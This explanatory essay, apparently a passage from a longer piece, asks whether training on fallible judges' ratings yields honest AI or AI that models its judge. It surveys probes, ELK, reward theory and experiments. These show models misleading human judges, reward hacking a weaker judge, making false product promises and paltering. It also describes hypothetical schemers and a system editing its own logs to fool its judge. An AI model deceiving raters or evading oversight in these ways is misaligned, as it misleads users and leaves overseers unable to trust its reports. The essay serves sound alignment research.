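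Another idea was to check answers against each other. If the reporter describes tampering in a case where people can see it, but denies it in an almost identical case where they can't, people may suspect that it is modelling them. A dishonest reporter then has to keep its answers consistent across many possible inputs, which might take more computation than telling the truth. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some cheating strategy would always exist, but they were much less sure that it would take little computation, and said their argument was "very far from watertight".

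The Alignment Research Center ran a contest for further ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* record 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and give a counterexample to each main family. One family tried to recognise the human simulator by its usefulness for predicting people. The counterexample was a scrambled simulator that nobody could adapt to any other task. Scrambling adds some length, but if simulation is much simpler than honest translation to begin with, the scrambled simulator is still the simpler of the two.

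Christiano and two colleagues were looking for a training method that would work in the worst case, so they rejected any method if they could describe a possible case where it failed, without asking how likely that case was. Their results show that honesty isn't necessarily the simpler rule, but not that it is the more complex one in any existing network. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the three of them no longer thought it was clear that the problem had any fundamental difficulty.

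### Directions that separate true from false

If a network already represents what is true in some compact form, the honest rule could use that representation. Researchers look for one in the network's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes a truthfulness probe as a classifier that is trained on the hidden states of labelled statements and then classifies new statements from their hidden states alone. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it finds one direction in the space of hidden states along which true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other.

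*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed one way such a direction could arise without anyone rewarding honesty. The researchers trained a tiny one-layer network on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false with false. Tracking which kind of text it was given helped the network predict what came next. It memorised individual facts in a few steps, and took longer to learn to separate true from false along a line. The researchers found a matching pattern in pretrained language models.

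This makes a compact representation of truth plausible, but the mechanism depends on which statements appear together. If writers who are usually accurate share a misconception, the false statement will appear among true ones, and the same process could lead the system to represent it as true.

There is also evidence that very little information is enough to find a useful direction. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took fifty multiple-choice questions and averaged the difference between a model's hidden states for the right answer and for the wrong ones. They then scored new answers by how far they lay along the resulting direction. On a set of science questions, this method picked the right answer more often than the usual method of choosing the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability:

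| Model | Highest-probability answer | Answer furthest along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 66.5% |

With four possible answers to a question, fifty labels contain at most 100 bits. Given the model and the list of questions, specifying the direction takes little more than those labels and a short averaging procedure. That is far below Christiano's 10,000 bits for honesty. But a rule that is right two-thirds of the time is a poor version of the honest rule, and getting the remaining third right could take many more bits. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which may reflect more caution about the result.

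A deeper difficulty is that the same 100 bits also specify a judge's beliefs. A competent judge answers ordinary science questions correctly, so the labels for "true" and "what the judge would say" are identical on those questions. The network's own representations then determine which property the direction picks up.

Armstrong and colleagues report that a direction they fitted to the science questions also worked on related school subjects, where it beat the usual method by 6 to 20 percentage points. It did not carry over to TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where the true answer differs from a typical person's. A separate direction fitted to TruthfulQA worked well there, with 72% to 81% of answers correct, but in two of three models it was nearly at right angles to the others. The two tests differ in other ways as well, so misconceptions may not be the reason. Still,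 if truth has a separate direction for each kind of question, an honest rule has to store many directions and a way to choose among them, which makes it longer.

### Truth or somebody's opinion

An older line of research tried to find truth without using any labels. If it worked, the judge's mistakes could not enter through the labels at all. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each claim, the researcher presents the model with two versions, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and records the hidden states. A probe turns these into two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

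(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one. The second pushes one of them towards zero, so that the probe can't satisfy the first by assigning 50% to everything. On ten varied datasets, CCS beat asking the model directly.

But many properties besides truth satisfy this formula. If Alice believes a claim, she generally disbelieves its negation, so "Alice believes this" passes both parts of the test as well as "this is true" does. The judge's opinion would pass too. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the prompt and found that CCS could end up classifying statements by whether the character agreed with them.

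The best recent test, reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, covers a much wider range of methods. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used maths word problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They marked one solution to each problem at random, so the mark carried no information about which was correct. They then applied each method to Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion adjustable numbers. The methods included CCS, several ways of prompting the model, and a probe trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger.

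| Mark on a randomly chosen solution | Typical effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A character agrees with it | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points |
| Additional punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy |
| A change of tense | Most stayed within 2 points |

Somebody's agreement was therefore the hardest of the three features to ignore. This matters for simplicity because methods of this kind tend to find the most prominent property in the hidden states, and a prominent property is probably simple for a learned rule to pick out. In a second experiment, Canavan and colleagues used political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. Even with a prompt about accuracy, almost every method produced labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy.

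In these experiments, researchers searched a finished model, and training on ratings may not favour the same properties that they found. The prompt also stated the character's opinion, whereas a system that models its judge normally has to infer what the judge thinks. Still, the experiments undermine the assumption that truth is the easiest thing to find inside a network, because they suggest that whether someone agrees with a claim can be at least as easy to find.

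Canavan and colleagues also tested questions of the kind Karnofsky had in mind. They mixed maths solutions with political value judgments, such as typical liberal or conservative claims, and applied the methods to the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and intermediate scores to the value judgments. None of the methods that worked without labels for the task did this reliably. Some were good at separating correct maths from incorrect maths, but all of them were about as confident about the political claims as about the maths. So a direction that works on questions with definite answers doesn't also identify the questions without them, and the honest rule would need an additional part to do that.

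### How much more the network knows than it says

Several papers from late 2026 ask whether hidden states reveal errors that the model's visible behaviour does not. Most find only a small difference.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares how well a hidden-state probe and features of the question, such as its subject category, predict whether a model will answer correctly. The probe improved predictions by 2.4 percentage points, which was within the noise. The paper points out that correctness is a relation between an answer and the world, and that a model "need not represent" it.

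*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much a model's hidden states improve error detection over its output alone. It uses AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On multiple-choice questions, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where correctness depended on whether an identifier existed in a database, they raised it by less than 0.005, but the output alone was already close to perfect on that task.

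Some earlier findings of hidden knowledge may also have been artefacts. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the answer text match or beat hidden-state probes in the setting where researchers had usually claimed that models know more than they show. The paper does find a real gap in a controlled task, where the model must judge a claim about where an ant ends up after walking on a grid. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow, they scored 0.58 and 0.54, so there was little knowledge for the probe to find.

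These results are evidence against the network having a large amount of accurate information that its answers leave out. They are weaker evidence about which rule is simpler. If the network has a compact representation of truth and already uses it to answer, a probe will add almost nothing to the output, but truth-telling will still be simple. The argument about judges also concerns questions where the system has more accurate information than the judge, while these tests mostly measure whether it has more accurate information than its own answers show.

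The trend with model size may matter more. The counterexample to the complexity penalty assumed that translation gets harder as the predictor grows, and *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) offers weak evidence for this. It uses linear probes on the hidden state to predict, before the model writes anything, whether the model knows the answer to a question. The best probe scored 0.953 on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.923 on Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 on Gemma-4-31B. The larger models knew more answers, but the probes predicted less well which ones they knew. Three models from two families are too few to establish a trend, and whether a model knows an answer is a different property from whether a statement is true. If the decline continues in larger models and also occurs in probes for truth, the simplicity objection will be weakest for the highly capable systems that Karnofsky's argument is about.

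## Whether training finds the best-scoring rule

Even if the judge-modelling rule scores higher than honesty and is no more complex, a system will learn it only if training finds it. Karnofsky assumes that training does, which lets people predict what a system will learn by asking what would score best, without following the training. Critics object that the training algorithm never compares whole rules.

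### What one training step does

In a typical training step, the system produces several answers to the same question, which differ because it chooses words partly at random. The judge rates the answers, and the algorithm then adjusts the network slightly to make those with above-average ratings more likely and the rest less likely.

The rating only sets the direction and size of the change to the network. The system doesn't need to receive the rating as an input, or represent it at all. Training strengthens whatever processing helped produce a well-rated answer, and the next step starts from the changed network.

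A pattern's growth therefore depends on how often the system already uses it. Suppose a network agrees with the judge's published views in a fraction p of its answers, and that these answers earn r₁ on average while the others earn r₀. In the simplest case, one adjustable number sets the log-odds of agreeing, and each step changes those log-odds in proportion to

p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀)

How fast a pattern spreads in training depends on how often the system uses it at the start, as well as on the score gap. If that starting frequency is zero, the pattern never grows, however well it would score. A pattern that starts in one answer per million takes about a thousand times as long to reach half of all answers as one that starts in one per thousand. A score gap ten times larger makes the rise only ten times faster. Training also samples a limited number of answers. If the system would use the pattern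 once in a million answers and training samples 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the pattern never appears.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics of this general kind. Real networks don't follow the formula strictly, because a rare pattern can share processing with a common one and grow along with it.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people misunderstand what reward does. He imagines someone training an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens the processing active in the network at that moment, which recognises trash and picks it up. The AI may later learn that the button changes its own network, but this knowledge gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened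 a tendency to act for the button's sake.

Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. He doesn't expect reward to become a trained system's main goal. A counterargument is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce systems that pursue reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who pursue genetic fitness. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for everything that goes along with it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects.

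Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the highest-scoring behaviour, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold in practice. Value iteration, an algorithm with such a guarantee, keeps a table of how valuable each situation is and repeatedly passes value back from each situation to the ones that lead to it. A large reward anywhere therefore eventually attracts the learner. A person who learned this way would be compelled to cross the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. But real systems never explore thoroughly enough to meet the theorems' conditions, because an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself.

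The argument applies less to the judge-modelling rule than to reward optimisation, because a system can follow the rule "say what the judge believes" without valuing reward or having any concept of it. The red-object example also depends on reward and goal always coinciding, which they don't when the judge is fallible. In the earlier example of 100 questions, an accurate answer earned nothing on the five questions where the judge was wrong, so selection for score worked directly against accuracy. Critics of Turner's essay similarly argued that, unless the ratings are perfect, ordinary training already contains cases where doing the task and earning the reward require different behaviour.

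Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed what happens when this kind of training starts from a language model. Developers now usually start from one, and a language model has learned about graders, raters and reward from text before it receives its first rating. It may therefore already have processing that concerns what the judge wants, which training could strengthen. Turner has since accepted this and thinks reward optimisation is more likely than he did before, although he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

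### Which behaviours the system tries

Of Turner's arguments, the one about exploration applies best to judge-modelling. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) argues that exploration determines which behaviours and motives the reward ever evaluates. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think this already affects current models. Many models probably finish training without using tricks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

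Limited exploration protects against some behaviours better than others, and it is a poor defence against simple ways of pleasing a judge. A system only has to give a false answer occasionally to be rewarded for matching a judge's misconception. If the misconception is common, it appears in the text the system learned from, so the system will sometimes repeat it by chance. The system can come across flattery just as easily.

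Training might be less likely to find elaborate strategies. Cotra's *Appendices* (2022), a supplement to her essay, describes a system that edits the logs of its own actions before the judge sees them. She is unsure whether a system would attempt this during training. But if it tried it even once, as an experiment, and succeeded, the next update would strengthen whatever led to the attempt. A later penalty might not be enough to reverse the change.

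General modelling of the judge falls somewhere between flattery and tampering in how easily training finds it. A language model already predicts what many kinds of people would write, so it has most of the abilities it would need. But it may rarely use them to choose its own answers, and nobody has measured how often a model does this before training on ratings begins.

### Honest habits formed early

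Early in training, a system may be too weak to anticipate its judge's mistakes. Accurate answers are then the best it can do, so training strengthens whatever produces them. Optimists suggest that the resulting habit could persist even after the system becomes able to score better by anticipating those mistakes. The result of training would then depend on the order of events as well as on what scores best at the end, which is called path dependence.

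Mallen and Shlegeris give an example of how such a habit could last. A system tries cheating early in training, and the developers catch it a few times. The penalties make it stop cheating altogether, so it never discovers a subtler method that would have escaped notice and scored higher.

Cotra doubts that an early habit of honesty would survive if training went on to reward deception steadily. She thinks judges have many errors and biases, so deception would keep having chances to be rewarded. By the formula above, whether the habit survives depends on how firm it is. If the honest system still sometimes gives the judge's false answer, each one that earns a higher rating makes the next more likely, and enough training will wear the habit down. If the system never gives such an answer, training has nothing to reward. Cotra's reply is therefore stronger for errors the system already makes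 sometimes than for strategies it would have to invent.

Chance alone can lead training to different results. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a two-billion-parameter model 60 times, using two versions of the self-rating question. All the runs started with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. One ended up professing love for the universe, another wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense, and another gave itself top marks by declaring its answer complete. However, the model chose its own reward after each answer, so a small early change could alter what counted as a good score for the rest of the run. A fixed judge would pull all the runs towards the same answers, but Zhong's experiment can't show how strongly.

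### The preference for simple functions

Neural networks favour simple functions even before training. In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave small networks random parameters and recorded which functions they computed. Simple functions turned up far more often than complex ones.

Cotra had heard versions of the simplicity objection from several people and didn't find them compelling. She expects the difference in reward to be consistent and easy for the system to notice, so a mild preference for simplicity would be unlikely to outweigh it.

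*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) is more specific about how simplicity and reward interact. It predicts that training should begin with simple policies that have high regret, meaning their reward falls far short of the best possible, and move to complex policies that have low regret. The paper measures a policy's complexity with the local learning coefficient, a number that describes the shape of the regret function around a particular setting of the network and is low where many nearby settings do about equally well. It bases the prediction on a proof that this coefficient governs how an idealised learner spreads its probability over policies.

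The researchers checked the prediction in a gridworld, a simulated grid of squares where an agent moves around. Regret fell in sudden drops, and the coefficient rose at the same moments. The small transformers that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on the urn task changed strategy in the same order. If large models behave like this too, simplicity mainly determines what a system learns first, and the amount of training determines whether it later switches to another rule. A system could then learn a simpler honest rule first and later abandon it, unless developers stopped training early enough. The gridworld results don't show how long a language model would keep the honest rule, or whether honesty is the simpler rule for it.

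Optimists also note that trained networks often generalise well, meaning that they cope with situations unlike those in their training, and hope that honesty will carry over in the same way. Cotra also uses "generalise well" to describe a system that keeps finding ways to earn high reward in new situations, since it is continuing what it learned in training. Good generalisation is therefore evidence of honesty only if we already know that the networks learned to be honest.

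### Counting the possible rules

Another argument is based on counting possible outcomes, without considering the training process. Joe Carlsmith discussed a version of it in a report on scheming, which means behaving well in training to gain power later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, while a system that does what its developers intend has a much narrower range of possible goals. There are therefore many more possible schemers, so on this argument training seems more likely to produce one.

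Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks don't work. Far more functions fit the training examples but fail on new ones than fit both, so by counting functions we would expect networks to memorise their examples and learn nothing useful. In practice, they usually do much better on new examples. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which treats every possibility as equally likely. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, and there is no reason to expect training to follow any particular division.

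Critics answered that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that prevent memorisation. Nobody has yet found similar methods for preventing scheming, so success with memorisation doesn't show that the original worry was unreasonable. Some critics agreed that a strict count proves very little, but thought a looser version still provided some weak evidence.

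Most of this dispute does not affect the argument about fallible judges, because that argument compares scores. Counting possible goals becomes relevant when the ratings contain no errors and the two rules tie. Even then it would help little, as an experiment that Cotra cites shows. Researchers trained an agent to find a gem in a maze, and the gem was always yellow, so "seek gems" and "seek yellow things" earned exactly the same reward. When they later offered the agent a choice between a gem and a yellow object, it went for the yellow object. Predicting this would have required knowing what this kind of network easily recognises, which counting possible goals does not reveal.

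### Cotra's bet and what would change her mind

Cotra objects more generally to relying on any of these escapes. She considers it "dangerous and brittle to bet" that training will be powerful enough to produce a transformative AI, yet weak enough to favour good behaviour when a well-known alternative reliably scores higher. Training may fall short of the optimum in many odd ways, but she sees no reason to expect it to do so in the ways that would suit people best.

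Like her replies about the score gap, early habits and generalisation, this rests on argument rather than measurements. She calls her case conceptual and says she would change her mind mainly if shown a flaw in the reasoning. The optimists have somewhat more data, but most of it comes from small networks and simple tasks that involve no judge.

Cotra's *Appendices* also set out what kind of experiment would move her:

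1. Show that a model has some capability, such as recognising the colour red.
2. Describe a training procedure that should encourage the model to use it, such as rewarding the model for approaching red objects.
3. Predict that the model will instead do some other particular thing, such as approaching purple objects because training finds that more natural.
4. Run the training and show that the prediction was right.

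She would want many such results across different areas and expects them to be hard to produce. In her view, anyone who expects a powerful system not to exploit its judge is claiming to understand a specific way in which training consistently fails to find the best-scoring rule, and should be able to predict that failure in advance.

Exploration is one candidate. An experimenter could show that a model knows what its judge believes, reward it for agreeing with the judge's errors, and predict that it will stay honest because it never gives the false answers that would be rewarded. If such predictions held up widely, they would meet most of Cotra's conditions. Developers could then deliberately keep training from finding the best-scoring rule by controlling what the model tries. But developers want systems to explore, and a model that searches widely enough to find creative solutions to hard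 problems will probably also find its judge's weak points. This is why Cotra calls the bet brittle.

In 2022 Cotra doubted that experiments on the models of the time could tell her much, because the models lacked the necessary creativity and understanding of their own situation. She compared them to mice that aliens study to learn whether approaching humans are dangerous. That reason for doubt is much weaker now. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), for instance, refers to earlier work in which one of OpenAI's models reasoned more and more about its grader as training continued.

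### Selection among motives

Mallen and Shlegeris try to combine both sides' insights. Their behavioural selection model treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. They call a pattern a motivation if it favours whatever actions the AI expects to bring about some result. They use the word only to predict behaviour, without assuming that the network contains anything like a desire.

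To see which motivations should do well, they draw a diagram of causes and effects. In their example, a coding agent earns reward for passing tests and for a good rating from a reward model. Reward makes the patterns behind the behaviour stronger, and this gives them influence over what the AI does after training. A motivation fits the training well if pursuing it reliably increases that influence. Three kinds fit as well as possible in the simplest version of the diagram, and the motivation that developers want generally does not:

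| Motivation | What the AI pursues | How well it fits the training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or something closely tied to gaining influence | As well as possible |
| Scheming | A long-term aim that needs influence after training | As well as possible, if the AI judges its situation accurately |
| A kludge | A mixture of narrower aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | As well as possible, if the mixture has the right weights |
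| The intended motivation | What the developers want | Less well wherever the reward is flawed |

Any of the first three could produce the judge-modelling rule. A reward-seeker would follow it when a fallible judge gives the reward, and so would a schemer that wanted to survive training. A kludge might follow it only when answering questions for a rater.

If training simply found the best-fitting motivation, the intended one would lose. Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to do this, because developers won't optimise behaviour arbitrarily hard. They compare training to Bayesian inference, in which the final probability of a hypothesis depends on how well it explains the evidence and how plausible it was beforehand. A motivation's fit with the training corresponds to the evidence, and its starting plausibility comes from everything else, including what the model learned from text, how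 simple the motivation is to represent, and how much reasoning it requires. They advise treating the result of training as a draw from this combined distribution, so the best-fitting motivation is a strong candidate but not a certainty.

This leaves room for an outcome between the two pure rules, in which a mostly honest system could pick up a few small habits that earn the points honesty misses. Mallen and Shlegeris describe unintended motivations filling such gaps. In the earlier calculation in bits, a short addition to the honest rule was also favoured long before a full model of the judge. Such a system would earn nearly the highest score and still be honest on most questions.

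They also suggest in a footnote that penalising a well-meaning AI during training might change its beliefs and leave its motives alone. In their example, an AI that loses reward because it won't write the expected answer to a faulty test directly into its code may come to believe that the developers wanted it to do that. By the same reasoning, a system that Karnofsky marks down for saying that early societies were equal might become sincerely convinced that they weren't. It would repeat the judge's error while following the honest rule as well as it could. Its answers on that question would match those of a system that models the judge, but it would not predict a new judge's errors.

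Developers also influence the outcome after training by testing a model before release and retraining it if they dislike the results. Mallen and Shlegeris describe "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer the AI a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeking AI accepts, which reveals its motive. An AI that is mainly motivated to keep its influence turns the offer down, so repeated testing can favour motives that are hard to detect. For a judge-modelling rule, such tests are useful only where the developers know more than the judge did.

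The model's proponents acknowledge that if training is strongly path-dependent, asking which motivation fits best will predict little. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model's most important omission is the effect of an AI's own reflection on its motives.

### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Modern training covers many kinds of task, and Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that it may favour widely applicable patterns because it strengthens them more often. Turner acknowledged this possibility in 2022, noting that a broad range of tasks might all strengthen reward-based processing, while each specialised skill would be practised only in its own setting.

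A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose developers can run 100,000 practice attempts and divide them equally among tasks. Suppose also that a specialised habit improves only on its own task, while a general strategy improves on every task and carries a tenth of its gain on one over to each of the others.

| Number of tasks | Practice for each specialised habit | Effective practice for the general strategy on each task |
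|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 19,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,090 |

With ten tasks, the general strategy gets almost twice as much training as a specialised habit, and with a thousand it gets about a hundred times as much. Total training is the same in every row.

*Physics of RL* (2026) develops this idea in a more detailed toy model. It divides a system's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Each kind has its own success rate, which rises with practice, and some of the improvement carries over between tasks. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large enough advantage or if its success rate improves much faster. With more tasks, it can win even if it starts out much rarer. On logarithmic scales, the plot of the number of tasks required against the starting frequency is close to a straight line.

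The result holds only if reward-seeking is an advantage on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as specialised skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help the system when it reasons about reward, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. One commenter objected that the model leaves out the training needed to learn reward-seeking. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on the specialised skills, a system might do better to improve those skills directly.

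In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research aim to replace such arguments with measurement. Their mathematical framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that researchers can compare explanations for the change. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The researchers report that they verified the framework on several training pipelines and models.

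Honesty also works across many environments, so the same prediction favours it over a collection of narrow tricks and doesn't by itself favour modelling the judge. Judge-modelling gains an advantage when the tasks reward very different things. Telling the truth doesn't help win a chess game or get a program past a faulty test, whereas "find out what earns reward here and do it" applies to both of those tasks and to answering questions. If training consisted only of answering questions, honesty might get as much practice as judge-modelling, and the difference in their scores would then determine which one training favoured.

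Some people hope that a variety of judges will make their errors cancel out. If the raters include liberals and conservatives, experts and amateurs, exploiting any one bias won't work on all of them, so honesty might be the only strategy that does. Cotra accepts that uncertainty about the judge could make a system act less manipulatively, but she expects a capable one to look for clues about who is rating it and to rely on tactics such as flattery that work on nearly everyone. A habit of being helpful and honest might be good enough for a narrow set of tasks, but across very varied tasks a system would gain more by working out each time how to earn the reward. Cotra had no data for this claim, but it agrees with the later mathematical work. The most direct measurements so far conflict with each other. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls reward-seeking a "natural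 attractor" as this kind of training grows, but vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, could not reproduce that paper's effect in a different model.

### Training as a choice among characters

In a rival account, the training that comes before any ratings matters most. To predict text, a language model has to imitate many kinds of writer, from careful scientists to salespeople. According to the "persona selection model", later training mainly selects among these characters, and the chosen character then shapes the system's behaviour. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* describes motives as high-level features that a network uses to simulate a character. These features lie between the input and the features that determine individual words, and training may strengthen them along with the answers they helped to produce.

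On this view, the effect of rewarding an answer depends on what sort of character would have given it. Suppose an honest expert would give the judge's false answer 5% of the time, by mistake, and a flatterer would give it 95% of the time. If training works like updating on evidence, each rewarded false answer makes the flatterer 19 times more likely relative to the expert. Even if the expert starts out 1,000 times more likely than the flatterer, three such answers put the flatterer ahead. Questions the judge gets right don't change the odds, because both characters answer them the same way.

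An honest person who shares the judge's misconceptions would give the same rewarded answers as a flatterer. If those misconceptions are widespread, the model has read a great deal by such people, so training might lead it to imitate them and make the judge's mistakes without modelling the judge. Training would be more likely to produce a flatterer if the errors were peculiar to one judge, since few other writers would share them.

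*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives some reason for optimism. Models need human concepts such as honesty very early in their development to predict human writing, which makes those concepts more likely to structure their motives. The essay lists this among several differences between AI training and natural selection, which also weakens Turner's comparison with evolution. However, it acknowledges that a system can fully understand honesty without being motivated by it.

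In both accounts, ratings push behaviour towards higher scores, but the accounts differ on how far a system can move from the characters it has already learned. Mallen and Shlegeris think that the text current models learned from still influences them substantially, since these models are far from earning the highest possible reward. They expect that influence to shrink as developers train harder on reward, so that what scores best would become a better guide to what a system learns.

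## Experiments that train models on the approval of fallible judges

Researchers can test the argument by rewarding a model for approval on tasks where they know the correct answers and the judge does not. They keep the answers out of training, then compare how often the judge approves the model's output with how often that output is correct. If training favours whatever scores best, approval should rise more than correctness.

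### Approval without correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind with people as the final judges. A seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 read passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. Another model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

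During training, the researchers used automatic substitutes for human verdicts as the reward. For question answering, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained to imitate people's verdicts on similar answers and arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. For programming, people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check a program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

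The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs the judges accepted, before and after |
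|---|---|---|---|
| General reward model (question answering) | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Task-specific reward model (question answering) | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Two simple tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After models were trained on the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance because each question had only two possible answers.

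People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so laziness doesn't explain the result. Nor do a few gullible judges, since in each case at least 71% of the judges made more errors than before. In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness. Correctness then improved, and the remaining wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the training method could teach the task, and the flawed reward made the outputs misleading.

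The time limits probably matter, since a judge with an hour would catch more errors. The experiment also didn't vary the judges' skill.

In both of these tasks the models learned little about the task itself. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a case where the model had more to gain from honest work. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the solutions without an answer key and did not change during training.

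The trained model soon surpassed its judge at maths. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% when the researchers used the answer key as the reward. Accuracy then fell while the judge's approval kept rising, and the judge became worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. When the judge was even weaker, the model learned to exploit it faster. This order fits the idea that training can first strengthen an honest way of earning reward and later replace it with one that scores higher. But the experiment doesn't show that the honest way was simpler, or that the model reasoned about its judge.

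### Statements that depart from measured beliefs

The judge-modelling rule predicts that a system will give an answer its own information contradicts. An increase in wrong answers isn't enough to show this, because the model may be confused. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction in a simulated shop.

A customer asks an assistant for a product with some feature, such as 5G support. The customer can see only the price, while the assistant has product data that lists the feature as present or absent, or leaves it out. The researchers compared models before and after training them for immediate user satisfaction. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B.

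| The assistant's information | Claims that the feature is present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction rose sharply, and more than 80% of replies received the highest rating. The odds of a false or unsupported promise rose about 16-fold when the assistant had information showing that the feature was absent, and about 21-fold when it had no information about the feature.

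To find out whether the model still had the right information, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to an answer as its belief. They then calculated

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and whether the model asserts it. An index near 0 means that assertions follow beliefs closely, and one near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because its assertions would depend on its beliefs in reverse.

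The index rose by 0.285 after training. The model's measured beliefs stayed largely intact, so it had mostly stopped reporting what it knew, which is better evidence for judge-modelling than a fall in accuracy.

The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of the rule. The multiple-choice answers are outputs of the model, so they measure its beliefs only indirectly. More importantly, every customer wants to hear that the product has the feature, so a habit of saying yes would earn approval from all of them. That habit would also raise the index, because assertions that hardly vary can't follow beliefs closely. The model still promised an absent feature less often than a present one, so it was not simply saying yes every time.

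Training also increased *paltering*, which means misleading someone with literally true statements, such as describing a fund's strong past returns without mentioning its risks. A check that looked only for false statements would miss it. The measured harm to customers from paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale of how good a purchase was, and by the end it did more harm than unsupported claims.

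### Different answers for different judges

A system that models its judge should change its answers when the judge changes. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found behaviour of this kind in models trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*).

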